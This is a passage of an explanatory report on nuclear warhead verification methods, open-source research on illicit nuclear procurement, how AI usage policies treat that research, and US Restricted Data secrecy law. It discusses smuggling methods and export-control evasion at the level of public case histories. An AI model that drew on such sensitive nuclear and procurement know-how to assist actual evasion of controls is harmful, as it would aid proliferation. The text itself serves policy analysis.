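Templates can work with little data. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes a system from Sandia National Laboratories that uses just 16 numbers, each a count of gamma rays in one band of energy. The system was developed from equipment that the Pantex plant in Texas has used since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium components in containers. In a blind test of a different instrument, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, operators correctly distinguished 16 types of weapon and component. Such accuracy is useful to an inspector but would alarm a host country, because the same readings could reveal which type it was dismantling.

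### Inside an information barrier

An information barrier is equipment that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. A typical inspection would go like this:

1. The two governments agree on the question, the threshold and the design of the equipment, including its software.
2. They build several identical copies. Inspectors choose some at random to use and others to take apart.
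3. The host brings the container to the instrument. A detector inside a sealed enclosure records the radiation in full, and nobody sees the recording.
4. A processor in the same enclosure compares the recording with the threshold or the template.
5. The equipment lights a green or a red lamp and erases the recording. Inspectors then seal the container so that nobody can swap the object afterwards.

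Both sides have to trust the equipment. The host needs to know that it doesn't leak information, whether through a memory chip that keeps data, a stray radio signal or small differences in how long the indicator lamp takes to light. The inspector needs to know that nobody has faked the result, for instance with a hidden switch that turns the lamp green for any object the host chooses.

Measures that reassure one side can alarm the other. For example, the inspector would like to take the measuring instrument home after the test and examine every part, but the host can't allow this because the instrument might still contain data from the warhead. The inspector can therefore take apart only other copies of the instrument.

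Random selection helps with this. Kowitt's team describes a scheme in which the inspecting side supplies *n* copies of an instrument and the host checks all but two, destroying them in the process. An inspector who had secretly altered two copies would need the host to spare exactly those two. The probability of that is 2 / [n(n − 1)], which is 10% with five copies and about 2% with ten.

Modern electronics make the checking harder. A chip may contain millions of components far too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, and a malicious designer could hide extra circuits among them. One proposal is to build the barrier with a 1980s computer, whose parts are larger and simpler, though its software would still need checking.

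### What governments have tried

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for the agency to monitor fissile material from weapons while it was still in classified forms. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project throughout, writes in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties considered verifying that objects were warheads of a particular model, but decided this raised too many security problems. Instead the IAEA would accept classified objects without trying to establish that they were warheads or parts of warheads.

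The working group first looked for a measurement that could run without restrictions and still reveal nothing secret. It found none, so it chose to measure attributes behind an information barrier. The instrument would check for plutonium and measure its isotopic composition and mass, and the inspector would see only a pass or a fail. The final report found no technical obstacle to going ahead. But by then the Bush and Putin administrations had little interest, and the project ended without either country submitting any material. Russian scientists later completed an instrument with help from two US weapons laboratories and demonstrated it at Sarov in June 2009.

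The Trilateral Initiative is the closest governments have come to using such a system, and its technical record is encouraging. But its designers made the problem easier by dropping authentication, which would have confirmed that the plutonium came from a warhead. Confirming that a container holds weapon-grade plutonium helps keep it out of new bombs, whatever its source.

Britain and Norway tested a different arrangement, in which a country without nuclear weapons helps to design the equipment. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* describes their information barrier, which checks whether the ratio of two plutonium isotopes is above an agreed threshold. Since Norway could not work with weapons data, the partners replaced the plutonium in their mock weapon with two ordinary radioactive sources, cobalt-60 and sodium-22. They also rehearsed a full monitoring visit in Norway in June 2009. The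 exercise could show whether people follow the procedures and trust the information barrier, but not whether the barrier would recognise a warhead.

### Proving a match without measuring the secret

In 2014 Glaser, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a method that does not need the secret recording. It adapts the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for convincing somebody that a claim is true while revealing nothing else. They wrote that "sensitive information is never measured and so does not need to be hidden" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads*).

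Beads can illustrate the idea. Ann has two closed cups and claims that they hold the same number of beads, between 1 and 100. She wants to convince Ben without telling him the number, which is 37. Out of his sight, she puts 63 beads into each of two bags. Ben decides which cup goes with which bag, Ann pours each cup into its bag, and Ben counts 100 beads in each bag. He could have predicted that total before they started, so he learns nothing about the 37.

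Suppose Ann is lying, and the cups hold 37 and 30. She can prepare bags of 63 and 70 and hope that Ben pairs the 63 with the 37 and the 70 with the 30. Half the time he will pair them the other way and count 107 and 93. If they could repeat the test ten times on the same cups, with new bags and a new choice each time, Ann would have less than one chance in 1,000 of passing every time. Pouring empties the cups, but neutrons pass through an object and leave it ready for another test.

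From his counts of 107 and 93, Ben also learns that the cups differ by 7. The method protects Ann's secret only if she is honest, which gives a host another reason not to cheat.

For warheads, neutron detectors take the place of the bags. The host exposes the detectors to neutrons in advance, giving the most to the positions where the reference object will let the fewest through. When inspectors then put a matching object in the beam, every detector should end up with the same total, as if nothing had blocked the beam. Inspectors choose at random which set of detectors goes with which object.

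*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes a small version built at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. The stand-in for the warhead was a pattern of aluminium and steel cubes under a hood. Seven glass tubes stood behind it, filled with gel containing tiny liquid droplets, some of which turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. The tubes have no electronics to tamper with.

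The team aimed for about 1,200 bubbles per detector, summed over ten runs, and compared five arrangements of cubes.

| Object in the beam | Chance that a matching object would deviate at least this much | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Same pattern as the reference | 47% | accepted as a match |
| Pattern swapped left to right | below 1 in 10 quadrillion | clearly rejected |
| One steel cube added | below 1 in 10 quadrillion | clearly rejected |
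| One steel cube removed | about 3 in 10 quadrillion | clearly rejected |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 1.3% | borderline |

If inspectors rejected every object with a result as unusual as the borderline case, they would also reject about 13 of every 1,000 genuine ones, and each false alarm could become a diplomatic incident. The team suggests a stricter criterion or repeated tests. A host could also cheat successfully by luck. With ten objects, nine of them fakes, and a 10% chance that a mismatch goes undetected, the host would have a 19% chance of escaping detection in a single round.

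Random variation could also leak secrets. Neutron counts fluctuate, and an expected count of 1,200 typically varies by about 35 either way. If the fluctuations differed between detectors in a way that depended on the object, an inspector could average many tests and learn something about its shape. Philippe and colleagues show that, with careful enough preparation, the fluctuations depend only on the total count, which is the same at every detector. They tested one angle and one neutron energy, without any nuclear material, so the experiment is better evidence for the principle than for how well a future instrument would perform.

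### Encryption with a piece of metal

An MIT group led by R. Scott Kemp published another method in 2016. When a beam of high-energy photons hits an object, each isotope in it absorbs and re-emits photons at characteristic energies, so the returning signal depends on what the object contains. The host places a foil of secret composition in the beam's path. The inspector measures the reference warhead and then the candidate, using the same foil for both, and compares the two signals. A match supports the claim that the objects are the same. The inspector can't determine a warhead's composition from either signal, because he or she can't separate the warhead's contribution from the foil's.

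Kemp promoted it as "the first unspoofable warhead verification system", although nobody had tried the method on a warhead. The group's follow-up, *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017; published in a journal in 2018), reported that the method could distinguish "genuine" stand-in objects from hoaxes in realistic measurement times.

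The 2026 experiment by Kowitt's team combines a secret foil with a new kind of information barrier. The experiment uses neutrons, which different isotopes absorb at different energies, and a circuit with no digital processing. The circuit has about 500 parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or test by hand. Only 15 carry the raw signal. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive within two agreed time windows, one in which uranium-235 absorbs strongly and one in which it does not, and rows of small lights show the totals.

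The researchers used HEU as the reference and depleted uranium, which has very little uranium-235, as the hoax. The ratio of the two counts was 0.372 for the HEU and 0.482 for the hoax, a difference of six standard deviations. Two separate measurements of the HEU agreed closely.

This is probably the most convincing way so far to check the electronics, because it replaces an impossible inspection with a tedious but feasible one. The detection result is less impressive, since HEU and depleted uranium differ about as much as two uranium samples can. The team used only the two days when its neutron source was stable, had no plutonium and hasn't yet tested fakes with the right material in the wrong shape. The work also leaves open how the parties would certify the detector and cables, which an inspector or host could tamper with too.

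### Software as the inspector

Chinese researchers have taken nearly the opposite approach. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm*, Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) replace the stored template with a neural network. They trained the network on a large library of simulated measurements to judge whether a new measurement fits what the host has declared. According to Digital Watch's *China creates AI to detect real nuclear warheads*, the system scrambles the signal and uses a polythene wall between the warhead and the detectors to keep the design hidden.

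The work remains a simulation. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reported that the team had cleared only the first of three hurdles, training the system. It still had to convince the military that nothing would leak and persuade other countries to accept the system. Both look harder with a neural network than with a simple circuit. If a network learned from secret designs, its parameters might retain traces of them. Even an inspector with all the parameters would struggle to prove that none of them made the network approve a particular fake.

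Other recent work does not involve warhead physics. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) presents a protocol for tracking warheads. Each country would publish a cryptographic commitment to its records, which fixes their content without revealing it, and could later prove that the records satisfy the treaty. The commitment relies on a hash function, which turns a record into a short code that is hard to reverse. Because the United States and Russia might distrust each other's hash functions, the protocol combines two, so each side has to trust only one. A working prototype includes a Russian standard. The protocol can detect inconsistent records, but somebody still has to authenticate the object each record describes.

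### Where the research meets weapons design

The overlap arises mainly in simulation. Before building a detector, researchers simulate millions of random particle paths through an object to learn whether the detector would reveal a substitution. The simulation requires a description of the object, and for a real warhead, that description is the information verification researchers are trying to protect.

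Researchers outside government get around this in two ways. Some use simplified theoretical warhead models that earlier verification researchers published for this kind of study. Others use surrogates, such as the Princeton cubes. Philippe's team simulated its cubes with a standard particle-transport program from Los Alamos, and the results agreed well with the measured counts. This is a sound test of the method even though the cubes have nothing to do with a weapon. But both the models and the surrogates are less realistic than actual warheads. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that the more complex shapes of real components would complicate the signal, and that they might have to change the second of their two time windows, the one in which uranium-235 does not absorb strongly.

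Most questions in the field need no warhead design at all, as these examples show.

| A researcher might ask | What the answer requires |
|---|---|
| How many repeat tests would keep false alarms below 1 in 1,000? | statistics |
| How far do overlapping bubbles distort a count from a photograph? | geometry and detector physics |
| Can a host beat the protocol by preparing two kinds of detector set? | a proof about probabilities |
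| Does this program erase the recording before it lights the lamp? | the program's source code |
| Would the instrument notice a particular change to a weapon in service? | secret design information |
| Would an agreed threshold give away something about that weapon? | secret design information |

Government laboratories with cleared staff handle the last two kinds of question. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) was written mostly by people from US and Russian weapons laboratories, with some from the IAEA. Britain's programme included tests on real weapons, and a review by the British Pugwash Group (BPG, 2012) has a section on them. Universities can invent a method and test it on cubes, and the laboratories can then find out whether it works on real weapons. The US government has supported both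 the university and the laboratory work. NNSA, which helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, also helped to fund the Princeton cube experiment and MIT's photon experiment.

Some questions in verification research sound more dangerous than they are. Researchers have to think about how to build a fake warhead that would pass inspection, because a verification system gives little assurance if nobody has tried to fool it. The answer could help a government cheat on a treaty, but that government already has warheads. Researchers who want to prove that a measurement doesn't reveal a warhead's design must also try to reconstruct the hidden object from it. The same mathematics would help a proliferator only if the proliferator also had measurements of a real warhead. Both kinds of work are ordinary physics when done on surrogates and become sensitive when they involve an actual weapon.

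A developer therefore has good reason to let an AI model help with most of this research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), a report on a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, lists verification support among the lower-risk uses of AI that policymakers could prioritise. Researchers can often leave the word "warhead" out of a question, since comparing two sets of bubble counts is the same problem whatever object was in the beam. This is harder when they simulate one of the published warhead models, because the description looks like a weapon. A sensible boundary would allow help with running a published model unchanged through a detector simulation, but not with making the model more realistic, which is weapons design even if the purpose is a better test of the detector.

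## Can a model tell research on illicit procurement from help with it?

Researchers who design warhead checks can often rephrase a question to leave out the weapon, but investigators of illicit procurement can rarely leave out the smuggler's method, because they are studying it.

Smugglers have to get around export control laws. Governments list goods that are useful for weapons, and an exporter needs a licence to ship them to certain countries or customers. Many of these goods are "dual-use", meaning they also have ordinary industrial uses. Governments also publish lists of companies that exporters may not supply without permission. Sanctions go further and can ban nearly all trade with a country, company or person.

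### How nuclear programmes buy what they cannot make

A. Q. Khan made purchases for Pakistan's centrifuge programme before he began selling to other countries. According to exportcontrols.info, a website on illicit nuclear trade, he said in a 1999 interview with the Egyptian newspaper *Al-Ahram* that the programme had depended mainly on offshore front companies, including some in Japan and Singapore.

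Khan's largest known sale was to Libya, which wanted a plant with 10,000 centrifuges. *AQ Khan Redux?*, from the London defence research institute RUSI, puts the number of parts at around 1 million, or about 100 per machine. The network split this work among many firms, so a workshop that made one component had little chance of recognising the whole project. According to Dawn's *Khan network supplied N-parts made in Europe, Southeast Asia*, investigators who visited Libya's nuclear sites identified roughly half a dozen key workshops, each of which the network had chosen for the component it could make.

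The best-known workshop was in Malaysia. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nonproliferation*, a Dubai company controlled by a Sri Lankan businessman, B. S. A. Tahir, received the workshop's parts and loaded them onto a German ship bound for Libya by way of Italy. In October 2003 the authorities removed the cargo from the ship, the *BBC China*, at the port of Taranto. It was the workshop's fourth shipment, so three others had presumably got through. American and British intelligence had been following the network, and ordinary customs checks might well have missed this shipment too. Laufer (2005) wrote in *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* that nobody yet knew the full extent of Khan's dealings.

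A case from June 2026 involves much more ordinary goods. US authorities arrested Jamshid Ghomi, the head of a computer networking company in Tehran, on a charge of conspiring to violate sanctions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *CEO of Iran Tech Company Arrested on Federal Charge*, prosecutors allege that he made hundreds of purchases of networking equipment through his own eBay and PayPal accounts, and used front companies and intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to hide the destination. They also allege that more than 250 tonnes reached Iran between 2014 and 2018, and that the company's customers from 2017 to 2023 included the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran, which runs the country's enrichment programme. Ghomi is presumed innocent, and the court scheduled his arraignment for 13 July, as Hilotin (2026) reported in *Jamshid Ghomi, California-based tech exec arrested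 for supplying US tech to Iran*.

If the allegations are true, the American sellers saw no sign of a nuclear link. They sold network equipment to a buyer who appeared to be outside Iran, and only a small share of the Iranian company's business was with nuclear and military customers. The Institute for Science and International Security similarly concluded from an earlier network based in Dubai and Malaysia that US companies often cannot detect such schemes on their own.

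### Why more of the tracing falls to outsiders

For almost fifteen years, a UN panel of experts published detailed reports on how North Korea evaded sanctions, naming ships, companies and individuals. Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate in March 2024, and it ended on 30 April. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, later set up their own monitoring team without a UN mandate.

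UN sanctions on Iran then returned in September 2025, after Britain, France and Germany declared that Iran was not keeping to the 2015 nuclear deal. Russia and China dispute the sanctions' validity, so Russia may consider a shipment lawful that Britain considers illegal. Exporters and banks now have more Iranian transactions to check, and governments agree less on what counts as a violation. Both changes probably raised demand for research from outside government, although nobody appears to have measured by how much.

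Several organisations research illicit procurement. The Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a Washington non-profit, specialises in large sets of trade and company records. Project Alpha at King's College London has studied illicit nuclear trade and advised companies on how to avoid it. RUSI and the Institute for Science and International Security publish case histories. None of them can inspect cargo or order a bank to hand over its files, so they work mostly from records that anyone can obtain or buy.

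### From a seized crate to a rated finding

An investigation often begins with a seized item or a company that a government has already listed. Suppose customs officers stop a crate of vacuum pumps ordered by a trading firm in Dubai. Once the firm's name is public, an investigator can look it up in a corporate registry, note its directors, address and founding date, and search for the same people in other countries' registries. *Using open data to combat transnational criminal networks*, an article by C4ADS in the World Customs Organization's magazine, WCO News, also lists tax registries, property listings, court documents and intellectual property records as useful sources.

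Names are hard to match across these registries. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Dual Pakistani-Canadian National Arrested for Years-Long Scheme* gives three versions of the name of a man who allegedly supplied Pakistan's nuclear, missile and drone programmes through a Canadian company from as early as 2003 until 2019. The department's *Five Men Indicted for Operating an International Procurement Network* concerns a front company in Rawalpindi called "Business World", which is a poor search term. Names in Urdu, Persian or Chinese can also have several English spellings, and different people can share all of them.

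The investigator next reads trade records to see what the company bought, from whom and when. Some customs services release or sell data on individual shipments. If a country's own data are poor, its trading partners' records can fill some of the gaps. C4ADS used this method in a report on Chinese defence networks, summarised by OODA Loop, because the Chinese data were expensive, unreliable and incomplete. It also looked for companies that shared officers, which helped it find unsanctioned firms within very large groups, one of which had more than 2,900 companies.

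Margolin and Bukharin (2020), two C4ADS analysts, followed three companies for several months and concluded that the companies were buying illicitly, based on their trade, locations and corporate ties. C4ADS's *Trick of the Trade* (2020) applied similar methods to millions of records. Governments had already listed more than 100 entities buying for Pakistan, and the study found 46 others at high risk of illicitly procuring for the country's nuclear programme. For India, the researchers used public tenders to identify 222 companies that had contracts with nuclear facilities outside international oversight. A company on either list has not necessarily broken the law, and the Indian government had published the tenders itself.

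Investigators also check companies for known warning signs, such as goods that do not fit the buyer's business. Nearly every sign can have an innocent explanation, so investigators finish by rating their confidence in the finding. An honest firm that is wrongly accused can lose its bank account.

If 100 of 100,000 trading companies secretly buy for a weapons programme, a warning sign that appears in 90% of the guilty companies and 5% of the honest ones will flag 90 guilty companies and 4,995 honest ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged companies are guilty. A second sign might be sharing a director with a listed company, which is true of half of the guilty companies but only one honest company in 1,000. If the two signs are independent, about 45 guilty companies and 5 honest ones will have both, so a company with both signs is guilty about 90% of the time. But an investigator who requires both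 signs will miss about 55 of the 100 guilty companies.

This result depends on correct name matching. If careless matching falsely linked one honest company in 100 to a listed firm, both tests would flag about 50 honest companies, and the chance that a flagged company was guilty would fall from 90% to about 47%. A language model that treats two people with similar names as one person could therefore do more harm than a model that refuses to help.

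### What automation has added

The strongest evidence that software helps comes from a two-year project by C4ADS and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. C4ADS's *Signals in the Noise* (2021) describes how the researchers used machine learning to find previously unknown high-risk companies in public trade data. They searched more than 4 million transactions, according to Physics Today's *New tools are proposed to prevent nuclear proliferation*. NTI's *Machine Learning Boosts Capacity to Expose Illicit Nuclear Trade* estimates that automation could save hundreds of analyst hours and help find twice as many potential high-risk entities as the team's earlier, more manual work.

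During the project, the US government added as many as ten of the companies found this way to an export control list. These listings are useful outside confirmation, though officials may have had other evidence. Measuring the method's error rate would still require checking the companies that the government did not list.

Newer studies cover related tasks. *Optimizing Geospatial Assessments for Nuclear Safeguards Applications with Large Language Models* describes a test at Argonne National Laboratory of language models that picked out locations from open-source text. Vague descriptions, misinformation and places with the same name caused difficulties, much as shared names do in company registries. *Integrating Econometrics and Artificial Intelligence to Assess the Impact of Trade* (Lee, Lim and Yim, 2026) examined open trade data as a way to judge how trade affects proliferation. Neither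 study tested whether a language model could trace a front company to its owner. Investigators have good reason to try using models this way, because much of their work is reading and comparing documents in several languages, but they would still need to check each link against the original record.

### What the usage policies say about export controls

Of the three developers' policies described earlier, only Anthropic's mentions export controls. It forbids users to acquire, sell or transfer weapons illegally, or to "circumvent regulatory controls (including licensing or export controls) for their acquisition or transfer". The earlier version preserved by ConductAtlas did not mention export controls, but it did cover regulatory controls on "weapons or their precursors". In the new sentence, "their" refers only to weapons, so the sentence does not cover equipment such as vacuum pumps. Someone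 who smuggles pumps for a secret centrifuge plant would still break the policy, because it separately forbids breaking the law and, in its nuclear clause, acquiring the precursors of nuclear weapons.

OpenAI's weapons clause covers "procurement", and a general ban covers "illicit activities, goods, or services". Google forbids content that facilitates violations of law, such as "instructions for synthesising or accessing illegal or regulated substances, goods, or services". Taken alone, the word "regulated" could include every item that needs an export licence. An honest exporter should still be allowed to ask how to apply for one, because the ban is on facilitating violations.

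None of these clauses stops a user from studying how a past scheme worked. The rules on privacy and surveillance may cause investigators more trouble, because they mainly map who is connected to whom. Anthropic bars users from tracking people without their consent by monitoring their activities or associations, even through data collected earlier. It also bars dossiers compiled to harass, intimidate, surveil or harm a person. An investigator who publishes the name of a front company's director may well hope that a government will sanction the director, and it is unclear from the policy whether sanctions count as harm. The policy protects journalism that serves none of the prohibited purposes, but it does not mention policy research.

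OpenAI's privacy rule covers "private or sensitive information", which arguably excludes a director's name in a public registry. Google, like Anthropic, forbids tracking people without consent. Investigators can run into these rules less often by asking about companies instead of individuals, but directors are often the best link between companies. Anthropic's policy also creates a difficulty for customs services because it forbids using the model to make or suggest law enforcement decisions, including decisions to investigate.

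### Similar requests, different purposes

Most requests in this field have a close counterpart that a smuggler might ask.

| An investigator or honest exporter | A smuggler |
|---|---|
| How did investigators link this convicted man's companies? | How can we keep anyone from linking our companies? |
| Which control category does this pump belong to, and why? | Which description would keep this pump out of that category? |
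| Which of these 40 buyers share a director with a listed company? | Which of our companies could somebody connect to a listed one? |
| What should a shipping firm train its staff to notice? | What should we change so that the shipping firm's staff notice nothing? |
| Is this customer on a sanctions list? | Is this customer on a sanctions list? |

The tense of a question helps with the first row. A question about a scheme that prosecutors have already exposed is about the past, and court papers usually contain the answer. But an analyst who advises a licensing office has to ask what Iran's buyers are likely to try next, and a smuggler can disguise a plan as a question about the past by asking what someone already convicted should have done differently.

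Investigators also tend to name real companies, while smugglers have good reason to keep their own names out of a chat. If a request includes names, a model that can search the web could check whether the case is public. The absence of names is weaker evidence, because an honest exporter may have to keep a customer confidential. Treating names as a sign of legitimacy also conflicts with the privacy rules, because a request with many names looks the most like profiling.

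A better test is whether an answer would make a transaction easier or harder for the authorities to detect. A forecast of Iranian purchasing methods for a licensing office would pass, and the smuggler's question about the convicted man's mistakes would not. The test is hard to apply because a state programme could present itself as a research institute.

A developer can rely more on what the user asks for, because the request is visible in the conversation. Investigators want explanations, charts of company links, and classifications with reasons. They have almost no use for a cover story, a false statement about the final customer, or a route chosen to avoid inspection. A model could refuse everyone who asks for these without hindering research much.

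Legitimate exporters need shipping documents, however, and a false one can look exactly like a true one. If a user asks for a statement that some pumps are going to a food factory, the model cannot verify where they will go. The person who signs the statement is responsible for its accuracy, and the supplier and the licensing office have to check it.

### Classification and warning signs

Classifying an item for export control means working out which legal category it falls under, usually from its technical specifications. *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tested language models on this task. It found the first results promising but called for tests with more realistic inputs and a wider variety of items. It also recommended a pilot programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that administers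 controls on dual-use goods.

To classify items well against export control lists, a model has to explain which specifications matter. Smugglers could use the explanation to misdescribe an item, but the lists are already public because exporters need to follow them. Refusing to classify items would hurt small exporters without lawyers and hide little from a procurement network. A model can reasonably refuse to word a description to get an item into a particular category, since an honest description depends only on the item.

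Some attempts to avoid a control are lawful. A manufacturer may redesign a product so that its performance stays below the licensing threshold, as Nvidia did openly with computer chips for China. A smuggler, by contrast, leaves the product as it is and changes the paperwork. A model should be able to discuss the threshold with the manufacturer's engineers, although for nuclear goods it might also have to consider whether the redesigned item would still be useful in a centrifuge plant.

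Requests for lists of warning signs are harder to sort by any of these tests. Such a request is in the present tense and names nobody, and the list looks harmless but could help a bank clerk spot illicit procurement or help a smuggler avoid detection. Governments publish these lists anyway, because they need thousands of exporters, banks and shipping firms to watch for the same signs. Refusing to provide one therefore protects as little as refusing to provide a textbook enrichment formula.

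Applying the list to a particular order can be more dangerous. An honest exporter whose order raises a warning should ask the customer for evidence, apply for a licence or cancel the sale, whereas a smuggler would want to keep the goods and the customer but change the wording. A model can therefore explain why an order looks suspicious and what would resolve the doubt, but decline to rewrite the paperwork to remove the warning. A single edit might correct a genuine mistake, but a series of edits that each remove a warning while the goods and buyer stay the same is much harder to explain innocently.

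It is uncertain how much a model would help a smuggler who got past these limits. Khan built his network without one, and such networks mostly need willing middlemen, bank accounts and suppliers who ask few questions. A model could be more useful to an inexperienced buyer, who might otherwise make the careless mistakes that investigators depend on. Refusal is therefore most justified when a user asks a model to review a planned scheme for weaknesses, even if the user calls it a test. A licensing office might want such a review to improve its own checks, but it could get most of the benefit by asking where those checks are weak.

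None of these distinctions matters if a filter reacts mainly to vocabulary, which is also a problem for cybersecurity researchers. A nuclear classifier would be much more likely to flag someone investigating the 2026 case than a buyer running a similar scheme. The investigator would mention Iran, enrichment, sanctions and front companies, while the buyer might ask only how to ship used network equipment to Dubai.

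## What does United States secrecy law say about nuclear information produced outside government?

AI companies write their own usage policies and can change them, but in the United States they must also obey the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. Most secrecy rules bind officials and contractors who have agreed to protect government secrets. The Act can also apply to a magazine, an inventor or a student who has never seen a secret document, and it covers nuclear information almost as broadly as a keyword filter would.

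The law grew out of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to Arvin Quist's history *Security Classification of Information*, many leading academic scientists had worked on that secret project, so peacetime controls seemed less strange to them than they would have before the war.

### What counts as Restricted Data

Restricted Data means all data on any of three subjects:

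1. the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons
2. the production of special nuclear material, which is the Act's term for plutonium and enriched uranium
3. the use of that material to produce energy.

The definition excludes only information that the government has declassified or moved to another category. Its third subject covers power reactors, but a textbook on them is lawful because the government has released most of that information.

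*42 U.S.C. § 2162* requires the government to keep reviewing Restricted Data and to declassify whatever it can publish "without undue risk to the common defense and security". The Act gives this job to the Atomic Energy Commission, which no longer exists, and the Department of Energy (DOE) now does it. The same section lets DOE and the Pentagon jointly move data about the military use of nuclear weapons into a category called "Formerly Restricted Data", which, despite its name, is still secret. The size of the US stockpile is in this category unless the government has released it.

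The department's regulations are more useful to an analyst than the statute because they separate subjects that the statute's definition groups together. The regulations, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (eCFR, 2018), list areas that officials should presume to be secret or open. The table shows the areas closest to analysts' work.

| Subject | Starting presumption |
|---|---|
| Basic physics, chemistry, mathematics and engineering | open |
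| General descriptions of how production processes work, and their theory | open |
| Ordinary physical and chemical properties of uranium and plutonium | open |
| Reprocessing technology that reveals no secret production rates or stocks | open |
| Details of critical steps or components in making nuclear material | secret |
| Detailed designs of nuclear explosives, including retired ones | secret |
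| Vulnerabilities of US weapons to sabotage or countermeasures | secret |

Under these presumptions, the separative work formula is open, but the engineering details of a centrifuge may well be secret. Most of the Iran analysis described earlier is also open, as is much of the detector physics behind warhead verification, though the thresholds for a real warhead would not be.

For new information, officials also consider questions such as whether it would significantly help an adversary or a terrorist group, whether knowledgeable people already know it, and whether publishing it would benefit public debate. An official who has significant doubt about the need for secrecy must not classify the information. Under the regulations, however, new information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is presumed to be Restricted Data until an official decides.

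A rule that the Department of Energy (2026) issued on 29 May would have made the regulations lapse after five years unless the department extended them. It also covered the regulations on access permits, which let private organisations use Restricted Data. The department withdrew the rule on 9 July after objections, but a companion proposal with the same aim is still pending, according to Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026). If the regulations lapsed, the broad statutory definition would remain without the list that narrows it.

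### Secret from the moment of creation

Officials normally have to decide to classify information, and they can do so only if the government owns or controls it. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Glimpse of the SILEX Uranium Enrichment Process* explains that the Atomic Energy Act has no such limit. Lawyers describe Restricted Data under the Act as "born secret", meaning that it is classified from its creation, whoever creates it.

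In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson apply the “born secret” doctrine to a Princeton undergraduate who discovers something independently. The example refers to John Aristotle Phillips, who in 1976 designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. Zhang and Henderson report that the government classified his work.

The main offences concern passing on or acquiring such information, and they depend on the person's state of mind. Thinking it up is not a crime. The U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data* and *42 USC 2277* set out the offences below.

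| Act | Who can commit it | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communicating Restricted Data | anyone | intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | life in prison |
| Communicating Restricted Data | anyone | reason to believe that the data will have such a use | 10 years in prison and a $50,000 fine |
| Acquiring Restricted Data | anyone | intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage | life in prison |
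| Disclosing it to an unauthorised person | current and former officials, military personnel, contractors and licensees | knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data | $12,500 fine |

An analyst who asks a model about centrifuges out of professional curiosity therefore does not commit the acquisition offence, even if the answer contains a secret. Publishing the answer is riskier. The phrase "any foreign nation" includes allies, so in principle a researcher who briefs a friendly government could be giving it an advantage.

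The government can also act before anyone has communicated anything. If the responsible agency judges that a person is about to break the law, Section 2280 of the U.S. Code lets the Attorney General ask a court to forbid the act.

The regulations complicate the idea that nuclear information is "born secret". If a private person generates information without a government contract, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can classify it, and must do so in writing and with a public notice. This can be read to mean that a private discovery is not secret until that decision. But the statute covers "all data", so it could also be read to cover the discovery from the start, since a procedural regulation cannot narrow a statute. Both readings can be partly right, because the written decision matters more when a private person invents something new than when they rediscover something the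 government has already classified.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The best-known test of the law involved secret information rediscovered outside government. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no access to secret documents and had worked from public sources and interviews, including some with Department of Energy employees. On 27 February the department received a copy with a letter from the managing editor asking it to check the article's technical accuracy.

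Officials decided instead that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data. They offered to help rewrite that part so the magazine could print the rest. The editors declined, and the government sued on 8 March. The next day, Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication. On 26 March he issued a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until a court has fully decided a case.

Warren gave his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin. He accepted that some of the material was public, but said the article contained concepts he could not find elsewhere. The government had argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the first atomic bombs, supported the government in a sworn statement.

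Warren also noted that the article had required skill, since Morland had to ask the right questions, recognise which facts were relevant and guess correctly. He compared Morland to the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the power of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine. Information could thus be available to an expert without being obvious to everyone else.

He worried that the article might help a medium-sized country avoid mistakes and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he did not regard it as a set of instructions. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, since the work takes large industrial facilities and many specialists. Only five countries then had the weapon, although the United States had first tested one more than 25 years earlier.

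American courts apply a heavy presumption against blocking publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case because the Papers were historical and no statute specifically forbade their publication. He relied on a narrow exception to this presumption that the Supreme Court had described in 1931, covering information such as troop movements in wartime.

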